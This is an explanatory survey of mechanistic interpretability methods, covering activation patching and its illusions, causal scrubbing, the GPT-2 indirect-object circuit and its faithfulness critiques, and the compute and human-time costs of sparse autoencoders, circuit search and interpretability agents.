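Editing a layer can successfully change a fact that the layer doesn't hold, and patching a single direction can be misleading in a similar way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect even though the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their example is a network with three neurons that copies its input, $x$. The neurons' activations are ($x$, 0, $x$), and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neuron 1 varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always zero. The table shows the effect of patching activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

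| What the analyst patches | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching neuron 3, which actually carries the input. The patched direction combines neurons 1 and 2 equally. Its strength rises from 0.71 to 3.54 because neuron 1 differs between the runs. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0), which switches on neuron 2. Ablation is also misleading, because deleting this direction gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0.

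Feed-forward layers have many directions in which this could happen. Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 XL has 4,800 more neurons than the stream has numbers, so at least 4,800 independent directions never reach the stream. Makelov and colleagues found a real case using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. In the task about who receives something, the search found a direction in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that the same mechanism helps explain the results of Hase and colleagues, because a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to patching one direction and so could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

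#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The group includes the inventors of distributed alignment search. In the example, the output also equals

(neuron 1 + neuron 2) − (neuron 1 − neuron 2) + neuron 3

which is $x - x + x$. On this view the suspect direction carries a real copy of the input, which another copy normally cancels. The patch changes the first copy to 5 and leaves the others at 1, and 5 − 1 + 1 is 5. Makelov and colleagues had considered this description too. They find it implausible in practice because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

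Wu and colleagues also criticise the test used to detect an illusion. The test discards the part of a direction that the next weights multiply to zero, then patches along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. For neuron 3, which both sides accept, the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the original effect. The suspect direction keeps 40 per cent. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length 1, which according to Wu and colleagues makes the loss of effect larger. In this network, however, patching along the rescaled part gives an output of 5 for both directions. Neither version of the test can separate the good direction from the bad one here.

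Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in feed-forward layers changed the model's answer as predicted in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. They see this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured shifts in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer.

The two sides agree on what the patch does. A direction that reliably changes the output is a discovery for someone who wants to control a network, even if the network doesn't normally use it. But the warning still holds for someone who wants to know what a layer encodes and uses, since neuron 2 is zero on every input. In the example, switching off each neuron separately shows that only neuron 3 matters, but in a real layer nobody knows in advance how to split up a direction. Makelov and colleagues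 consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem, and they show a successful case there, which they checked against earlier findings about the rest of the computation.

### Interchange interventions

A patch is more convincing if the analyst has to predict its result for many pairs of inputs. Interchange interventions, another name for activation patching, turn this into a score when the analyst

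1. writes down a small causal model with named variables, such as "the output is 'past' if the variable *tense* is past",
2. states where each variable is in the network, for instance along the direction (0.6, 0.8),
3. picks two inputs, a base and a source, and works out what the small model would answer for the base if *tense* had its value from the source,
4. patches that direction from the source run into the base run and records the network's answer, and
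5. repeats this for many pairs and counts how often the two answers agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network's output matches the small model's prediction. If the base is "The dogs bark" and the source is "The dog barked", the small model predicts "past". Patching the direction changes (4, −3) to (7, 1), which has a tense score of 5, so the network's output matches. If an analyst had located tense in neuron 1 instead, patching that neuron would give (3, −3), with a score of −0.6, and the output would not match.

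The network and the small model agree on pairs with the same tense even if the location is wrong, so the score is informative only for pairs where the answer should change. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of around 85 per cent for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task. Even an accuracy of 100 per cent would support the small model only for the interventions tested.

### Causal scrubbing

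In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed an even stricter test called causal scrubbing. The analyst explains which parts of the network matter and what information each one carries, then replaces everything the explanation implies can be replaced. If the explanation is right, the network should still perform the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda's example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. To scrub this explanation, an analyst

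1. takes the head's output from a run on "Nobel" followed by a random word, since the head should carry only "Nobel",
2. takes the neuron's direct input from "Peace" from a run on a random word followed by "Peace",
3. takes everything else from runs on random words, and
4. checks whether the network still answers "Prize", repeating the test with many random words.

If the head actually carried information about both words, scrubbing would reveal this, because the first step changes the second word. Replacing only the parts outside the circuit would not, because the head would still have its normal input.

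Results are rarely all or nothing, so the analyst compares the scrubbed network's performance with that of the intact network and of a network with everything replaced. The size of the explanation also matters, because one that treats every component and every detail of the input as important leaves nothing to replace, and so passes perfectly without explaining anything. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components than 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

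### Measuring contributions

Patching every neuron separately takes many runs. Some researchers instead estimate each neuron's contribution to the output from gradients and use interventions to check the result. The simplest estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$c_j = h_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

For the tense score of "The dogs bark", the two neurons have activations of 4 and −3, gradients of 0.6 and 0.8, and contributions of 2.4 and −2.4. Both neurons are strongly active, but their contributions cancel.

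In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues applied this idea to a 50-layer ResNet and 50,000 photographs. Because gradients can change abruptly, they averaged the gradients over ten steps, a method called integrated gradients. At every layer they studied, fewer neurons contributed substantially than were active. In early layers, a neuron that raised the score of the network's top answer at some places in an image tended to lower it at others. This tendency weakened in deeper layers.

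Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations, to find groups of neurons that act together. These groups matched the network's answer categories more closely than groups found from activations did, especially in intermediate layers. To test the groups, they switched off 2 per cent of the neurons, chosen from the two groups most closely related to "black widow". This greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other categories largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 categories, they needed to switch off fewer neurons to disable a category when they chose them by contribution than by activation.

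A neuron's contribution depends on which output the analyst measures. Shu edited the background texture of photographs shown to a vision transformer and weakened how strongly a fixed group of 384 neurons responded to the edit. On 264 new images, this increased the edit's average effect on the gap between one pair of category scores and reduced it for another pair. Weakening a second group's response did the reverse. The changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 in logits, and the work is a preprint by a single researcher. But both gaps were measured in the same run of the network, so differences between runs can't explain why they changed in opposite directions.

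Shu found a similar reversal in Qwen2.5. The same change to the model's activations favoured a different answer depending on how the prompt was presented, even though the weights and the two possible answers stayed the same. An analyst who finds that a direction promotes an answer therefore needs to report the prompts and the output that produced the result.

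## One investigation from first guess to final account

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads through several rounds of guessing and testing. The task has since become a standard test case for interpretability methods. Zhang and Nanda's example of a head that measuring probability can miss comes from work on this task, as does the direction that Makelov and colleagues called an illusion.

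### Choosing the task, the prompts and the parts

The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They made the sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

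Despite that average, the model fails on some sentences. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* describes a test on all 9 million sentences that fit the templates with the names in one order. The model failed for some names, such as Lisa. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7 per cent accuracy on the task, probably because the right name there had to score higher than every other word, not just the other name.

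Wang and colleagues analyzed attention heads because the task requires moving information between tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They left the feed-forward layers running throughout, although removing the first one reversed the model's preference between the names. Removing any other one did little harm, but removing all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The account therefore covers how heads pass information along, but not what the feed-forward layers do to it.

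The researchers removed heads by mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". An average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is a large part of the solution. Their average still preserves whatever all the sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. So the account explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it outputs a name at all.

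### The first guess

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. Using path patching, they replaced what each head sends directly to the output and measured the change in the logit difference. Only a few heads had a large effect, all in the last three layers. Replacing the contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while replacing those of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.)

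The three helpful heads gave an average of 59 per cent of their attention to the right name. The first guess was that they attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. They tested the guess in two ways:

- They compared how much a head attended to a name with how much it raised that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81.
- They took the residual stream at a name and passed it through the weights a head uses to copy, as if the head were attending to nothing else. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

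The second test is more informative because it shows that the heads copy names in general, not just the names they happen to attend to. The two harmful heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, did the opposite in the same test, lowering the logits of the names they attended to. The researchers speculate that these heads reduce the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake.

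### Tracing the signal back

This didn't explain why the name movers attend to Mary instead of John. An attention head compares a query from its current position with a key from each earlier position. The matches determine where it attends, and it copies a value from there. Wang and colleagues patched the inputs to the name movers' queries and found that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 mattered. Without these heads' normal contribution, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

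These heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing every name with a random one keeps the position correct but makes the name irrelevant. Swapping the first two names keeps the subject's name correct but reverses the position. The table shows the logit difference for each combination.

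| | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position and name information both affect the logit difference, but position has the larger effect. The logit difference is roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 if the information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and name is 0 if the name is random.

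The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so an earlier head must have put the first "John"'s position there. Another round of patching led to two groups of heads. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John". They use information from previous-token heads, which record at each word what came before it. Patching in a different position from these heads produced at least 88 per cent of the drop seen with the S-inhibition heads, while patching in a different name at the same position produced less than 8 per cent.

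Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences. After a second "John", they would normally help predict "went". Here the model instead uses their output as a pointer to the first "John", so an analyst who relied on the known label would have misunderstood their role. Wang and colleagues did not determine how the pointer works, and they skipped some checks on these heads for lack of time.

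### The heads that took over

To check for missing name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three known ones at once. They expected this to break the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and one of the negative name movers had begun to help. The same self-repair can make a layer look unimportant when an analyst removes it.

The researchers repeated the path patching with the name movers removed and added eight backup heads to the account. They call the choice arbitrary, since they kept every head that had an effect above 2 per cent and was not already in another group. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both. Wang and colleagues suspect that training with dropout produced the backups. Lad and colleagues later suspected the same cause for GPT-2's tolerance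 of missing layers.

The final account has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Layer | Heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Duplicate-token: 0.1, 0.10 |
| 2 | Previous-token: 2.2 |
| 3 | Duplicate-token: 3.0 |
| 4 | Previous-token: 4.11 |
| 5 | Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 |
| 6 | Induction: 6.9 |
| 7 | S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9 |
| 8 | S-inhibition: 8.6, 8.10 |
| 9 | Name mover: 9.6, 9.9; backup: 9.0, 9.7 |
| 10 | Name mover: 10.0; negative: 10.7; backup: 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 |
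| 11 | Negative: 11.10; backup: 11.2, 11.9 |

The circuit's heads are spread across 11 of the 12 layers, so no single layer explains the behaviour. The total number of heads depends on the threshold the researchers chose, since a threshold of 1 or 3 per cent could have given a different number of backup heads. The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the total as 28 heads instead of 26. The circuit makes up 18 per cent of the model's heads, but only 1.1 per cent of the model if one counts each head separately at each token.

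### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for judging the result. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference when only the named parts work normally. $K$ is any set of heads in the circuit, and $\setminus$ means "without".

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after losing the same heads, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$.
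- **Minimality:** every head $v$ matters in some situation, so there is a $K$ for which removing $v$ as well changes $F(C \setminus K)$ substantially.

Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to give the right answer. An account of just one of them would be perfectly faithful. But it would be incomplete, because if an analyst removes that mechanism from both the account and the model, the model still works while the account has nothing left.

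The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the weaker heads, was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1. An analyst who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred the simpler circuit and missed the backup heads.

The larger circuit fell short on completeness. There are too many sets $K$ to try them all. The circuit did well on random sets and on whole groups of heads, where the 13-head version did much worse. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make the larger circuit fail, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The 13-head circuit had similarly large gaps. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups in no obvious pattern, so they gave little idea of what was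 missing.

Every head met the minimality criterion, with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, but that threshold is low. Once all the name movers and negative heads were gone, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion also counts changes in either direction, and head 9.6 passed because removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

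The researchers also used their account to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should lead it to the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence for the role of repetition, although, as Wang and colleagues say, someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

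### The score depends on how one measures it

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the circuit's faithfulness with small changes to the method and found that the 87 per cent figure depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the circuit.

| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
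| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower when removing heads |
| Ignore the token positions at which each head matters | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as particular connections at particular positions, so the test that best fits their claim is to remove every other connection. The median score on that test was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

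The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average about 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower result on their data too and hides how much the circuit's performance varies between sentences. On some sentences the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can easily happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

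Some of these choices have a right answer, since a circuit described by its connections should be tested on its connections. Others define what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny hand-built transformer. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under the first method but not the second, even though the network's algorithm is known. Similarly, someone who wants to know why GPT-2 outputs a name at all should replace values with zeros instead of averages.

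### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. An ideal circuit should

- do better than the full model about as often as it does worse (equivalence),
- leave behind a network whose performance is unrelated to the full model's when someone removes the circuit (independence), and
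- contain no connection that matters as little as one added at random (minimality).

Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests, but the indirect-object circuit failed them all. The first test is very strict, because a circuit that reached 87 per cent of the model's logit difference on every sentence would lose every comparison. Failing the third test doesn't contradict the original minimality result, because Wang and colleagues had asked whether each head matters once certain other heads are removed, while Shi and colleagues asked whether each connection matters with the rest of the circuit in place. About 20 per cent of the connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

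The circuit did well on a more lenient test. It was significantly more faithful to the model than random circuits, even when these had 90 per cent of the model's connections. So Wang and colleagues had found something real, but had not identified exactly which parts of the model belonged to it.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with judging a circuit by how much damage removing it does. When they removed components by replacing their activations with those from altered sentences, removing the indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero, so the damage depends partly on the replacement values.

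### The same heads in another task

A circuit that served only one kind of sentence would be of limited interest. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first found the same circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, except that the larger model's negative head attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers its logit. This head was also the most important of all. The explanation suggested for GPT-2 small, that the negative heads hedge against mistakes, doesn't fit this head well.

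They then studied a task with different wording. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. Given one worked example, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time.

Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2 per cent of heads at each stage of both circuits. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would share about two. The figure of 78 per cent depends on the 2 per cent threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. The main difference was that the colour task used three heads that gather information from the question, in place of three inhibition heads and the negative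 head.

The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of marking the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. Later heads changed as the account of the names task predicted. This successful prediction about a different task is stronger evidence than the overlap. The intervention shows that the heads can work this way on colours, although they don't in the unaltered model.

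A model does not always reuse a circuit across tasks. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit in GPT-2 small for comparing years has essentially no overlap with the one for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites later work by Nainani and colleagues in which the model handled reworded prompts by reusing the names circuit with extra input connections, and it warns against assuming either reuse or failure in a new setting.

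### Checking a new method against an old explanation

Once an explanation is well known, researchers can use it to test new methods. But the indirect-object circuit is now so well known that a language model that appears to rediscover it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads but credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

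Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 small's circuit for comparing years as its reference. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had reported in 2023 that certain feed-forward neurons together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

The new method was a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the input to each feed-forward layer and uses a small number of learned features to predict the output of that layer and all later ones. The Goodfire researchers trained one with 589,824 features and found the features that most influenced the answer to the 1711 prompt. They then measured how each feature affected every possible answer for about 100 starting years.

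Some of the results matched the older explanation. The most influential features raised the logits of large numbers, and many of them were in later layers, where they also responded to large numbers in ordinary text. But there were several differences:

- Some features hardly took account of the starting year. One raised the logit of 62 even when the starting year was 90.
- Others worked only for a narrow range. One affected the answer only if the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a table than a comparison.
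- One raised even numbers after odd starting years. In other text it responded just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".
- One favoured *smaller* numbers, which is wrong for this task.

The choice of prompts may explain part of this. Hanna and colleagues selected neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire selected features using one, which could favour features specific to the year 11. Goodfire also studied features learned by a second network rather than the model's own neurons. The researchers picked the features they discuss by hand, for being clear or interesting.

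The older explanation is also an imperfect standard. It failed all three strict tests by Shi and colleagues, who could remove about half of its connections without making it less faithful. The agreement still counts in favour of the new method because the two approaches are so different, but where they disagree, the comparison can't show which is wrong.

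## The hours and the computation

Wang and colleagues needed several rounds of patching, guessing and checking to explain how one small model completes one kind of sentence. Most of the computations in such a search take little computing power. People's time is scarcer, and the published estimates of how much is needed are rough.

### Analysts' time

Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits in an attribution graph took a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt had only tens of words. An attribution graph shows which learned features influenced which others while a model answered a single prompt, and is made using a transcoder like the one Goodfire trained on GPT-2. The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every prompt takes three hours, including the failures, one satisfying explanation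 takes an average of 12 hours.

Both figures are informal estimates. The researchers judged which insights were satisfying, and they acknowledge that the share is difficult to quantify precisely. Even on short prompts, the explanations captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what they showed may have come from the tool rather than the model.

At three hours for every 50 words, analyzing 5,000 words of a model's written reasoning would take 300 hours if the effort grew only in proportion to length. It could grow faster, since each word can depend on any earlier one. Anthropic expects to need a better method and perhaps help from AI to make sense of the results.

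A much smaller figure, about five seconds, circulated in October 2026. HeadTopics reports that Nick Cammarata told MIT Technology Review he had spotted the V shape in the cat-and-car neuron in that time, after studying the model for thousands of hours. Both numbers are one person's recollections, and the five seconds don't include any checking, such as finding out whether the neuron also responds to pool tables. *Zoom In* also mentioned thousands of hours in 2020, when it asked what would happen if researchers were willing to spend that long tracing every neuron and its connections, but this was a proposal rather than a record of time spent.

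One person spending five seconds on each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 feed-forward neurons would need 427 hours to get through them all. At five minutes each, the work would take 25,600 hours, or nearly 13 years full-time. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such neurons with two poles each, so at five minutes a pole it would take more than 130 years full-time.

#### A large model with a small question

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues tested whether circuit analysis works on a large model, using Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how Chinchilla produces the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the correct answer's text.

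The standard techniques worked at this size. The researchers measured how much each component adds directly to the logits, looked at where the attention heads attend, and patched activations. They found a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that produce the answer.

The computation was probably not the main obstacle. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so there are 5,200 parts to patch if each feed-forward layer counts as one. Running the model on a prompt of 100 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations. Patching every part once therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁶, which is three minutes' work for a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. (In practice several processors would share the work, because the model is too big for one.)

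Explaining what the heads do was harder. Lieberum and colleagues found that the heads that choose the letter partly represent something like "the Nth item in a list". They could compress the heads' queries, keys and values a great deal without losing performance on normal questions. But when they replaced the usual labels with random letters, their account explained only part of the heads' behaviour. With the labels A, B, C and D, the third item is always C, so a head that tracks position looks the same as one that tracks letters. Testing only normal questions would have taken less time, but the explanation would have seemed more complete than it was.

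### Storing activations and training dictionaries

The computation needed for the other steps varies widely. Hinostroza and colleagues measured that ranking a model's layers takes minutes with the cosine score and a few hours with accuracy. Reading neurons requires only running the model on a lot of text. Using sparse autoencoders takes much more computation, because it requires training a second network for each layer.

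Google DeepMind has published the largest figures. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on the Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly a thousand terabytes) and trained hundreds of billions of autoencoder parameters. The work took over 6 × 10²² operations, more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

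These figures come from engineering records, so they are more trustworthy than the figures for people's time. But an analyst needs less computation than they suggest, because Google DeepMind released the trained dictionaries, and anyone studying a Gemma model can download one instead of training their own.

### What one layer would cost

An analyst with a different model has to start from scratch. The following estimate is for one layer, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It assumes that

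- the model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, like Llama 3.1 8B, and the layer is halfway through,
- the dictionary has 131,072 directions,
- training uses 4 billion tokens, and each stored number takes two bytes,
- running a network takes two operations per weight for each token, and training one takes six, and
- a processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour.

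With $N$ parameters in the model, $T$ tokens, a stream of $d$ numbers and $m$ directions, the number of operations is

$$\underbrace{2 \cdot \tfrac{N}{2} \cdot T}_{\text{running half the model}} + \underbrace{6 \cdot 2dm \cdot T}_{\text{training the autoencoder}}$$

The encoder and the decoder have $dm$ weights each, about 1.07 billion in total. Running the model up to the middle takes 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and training the autoencoder takes 2.6 × 10¹⁹. Together these take about 40 hours on one processor, or $120. The activations fill $2dT$ bytes, which is 33 terabytes. An analyst can avoid storing them by training while the model runs, but then has to run the model again for every new dictionary. If the activations are on disk, training a second dictionary with a different random seed would take another 18 hours and would show which directions recur.

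#### The price of labels

The dictionary's directions still need labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that labeling 1.5 million directions from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. Much of the saving comes from having the scoring model identify which texts a label fits, instead of simulating an activation for every token.

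At those rates, labeling the 131,072 directions would cost about $110 with the cheaper model and $740 with the more expensive one. Prices per token have changed since 2024, and a layer of a larger model may need longer examples than GPT-2 did.

Testing the labels by intervention is also feasible. Deleting each direction in turn on 100 prompts of 100 tokens requires running the model on 1.3 billion tokens, which takes about 15 hours.

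If a person checked just 1 per cent of the labels and spent five minutes on each, the work would take 109 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $5,500, more than 20 times the cost of training the dictionary and writing the labels with the cheaper model.

The table shows how the estimate grows, using the cheaper labels throughout.

| | One layer | One layer, dictionary 8 times larger | All 32 layers | All 32 layers, dictionaries 8 times larger |
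|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 131,000 | 1.05 million | 4.2 million | 34 million |
| Processor time | 40 hours | 165 hours | 620 hours | 4,600 hours |
| Storage | 33 TB | 33 TB | 1,050 TB | 1,050 TB |
| Labels | $110 | $910 | $3,600 | $29,000 |
| Checking 1% of labels | 110 hours | 870 hours | 3,500 hours | 28,000 hours |

Storage depends on the number of layers but not on the size of the dictionary. Processor time grows a little more slowly than the number of directions, because a single run of the model supplies the activations for every dictionary. Sharing that run doesn't reduce the time needed for labelling and checking.

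The last column totals 6.7 × 10²¹ operations, about a tenth of what Gemma Scope used. That seems reasonable, since Gemma Scope covered more than one model, took activations from several places in each layer, and included dictionaries of several sizes and sparsity levels. A real project would also have failed runs, which the estimate leaves out.

### Automated circuit search

The most repetitive part of circuit analysis is deciding which connections to keep. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts from all the connections between a model's components and works backwards from the output. For each connection, it

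1. replaces what the connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt,
2. measures how much the model's predictions change, and
3. removes the connection for good if the change is below a threshold.

The connections left at the end are the circuit. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections if whole heads and feed-forward layers are counted as components. On the task of comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of them, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was less successful at finding components that work against the right answer. On the names task, for example, it tended to miss the negative name movers.

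An analyst still has to pick the task, the prompts, the measure and the threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and the algorithm does not determine which size is right.

#### Estimating every patch at once

ACDC runs the model at least once for each connection, which is manageable for GPT-2 small but not for a large model. Chinchilla's 5,200 parts have about 13 million possible connections between layers. Testing each one on a single pair of 100-token prompts would take about 130 processor-hours, and an analyst would want to test many pairs.

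Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output measure, $m$:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many connections there are. For Chinchilla, this takes a fraction of a second per pair of prompts.

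In the two-neuron layer, the estimate is exact. Neuron 1's activation is 4 for "The dogs bark" and 7 for "The dogs barked", and the gradient of the tense score with respect to it is 0.6, so the estimated effect of patching neuron 1 is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Running the patch raises the score from 0 to 1.8.

The estimate can fail when later layers are not linear. Suppose the next layer outputs only the part of the tense score above 2. Patching both neurons raises the score from 0 to 5, so the output rises from 0 to 3. But at a score of 0, a tiny change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. An analyst can catch some of these errors by patching the components that seem most important, but that won't reveal a component whose estimate is near zero.

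Despite this weakness, Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that the estimates recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. But given how the hand-found circuits fared in Shi and colleagues' tests, when a method's result differs from one of them, the error may be in the hand-found circuit.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released a library that generates attribution graphs for popular openly released models, along with a website where anyone can explore the graphs for their own prompts. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work, in collaboration with Decode Research. The library saves people outside the large companies the effort of building such a tool, but they still need a few hours to read each graph.

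### Agents that design experiments

A search algorithm returns a list of components but no description of what they do. Interpretability agents are meant to supply that description. An agent here is a language model that can run experiments on another network, read the results and choose what to try next.

An early example is MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). It investigates what neurons in vision models respond to, work that the curve-detector researchers did by hand. It can look up the photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit images and measure how the activation changes. If the top photographs show dogs on grass, it might generate one image of a dog on a beach and another of an empty lawn.

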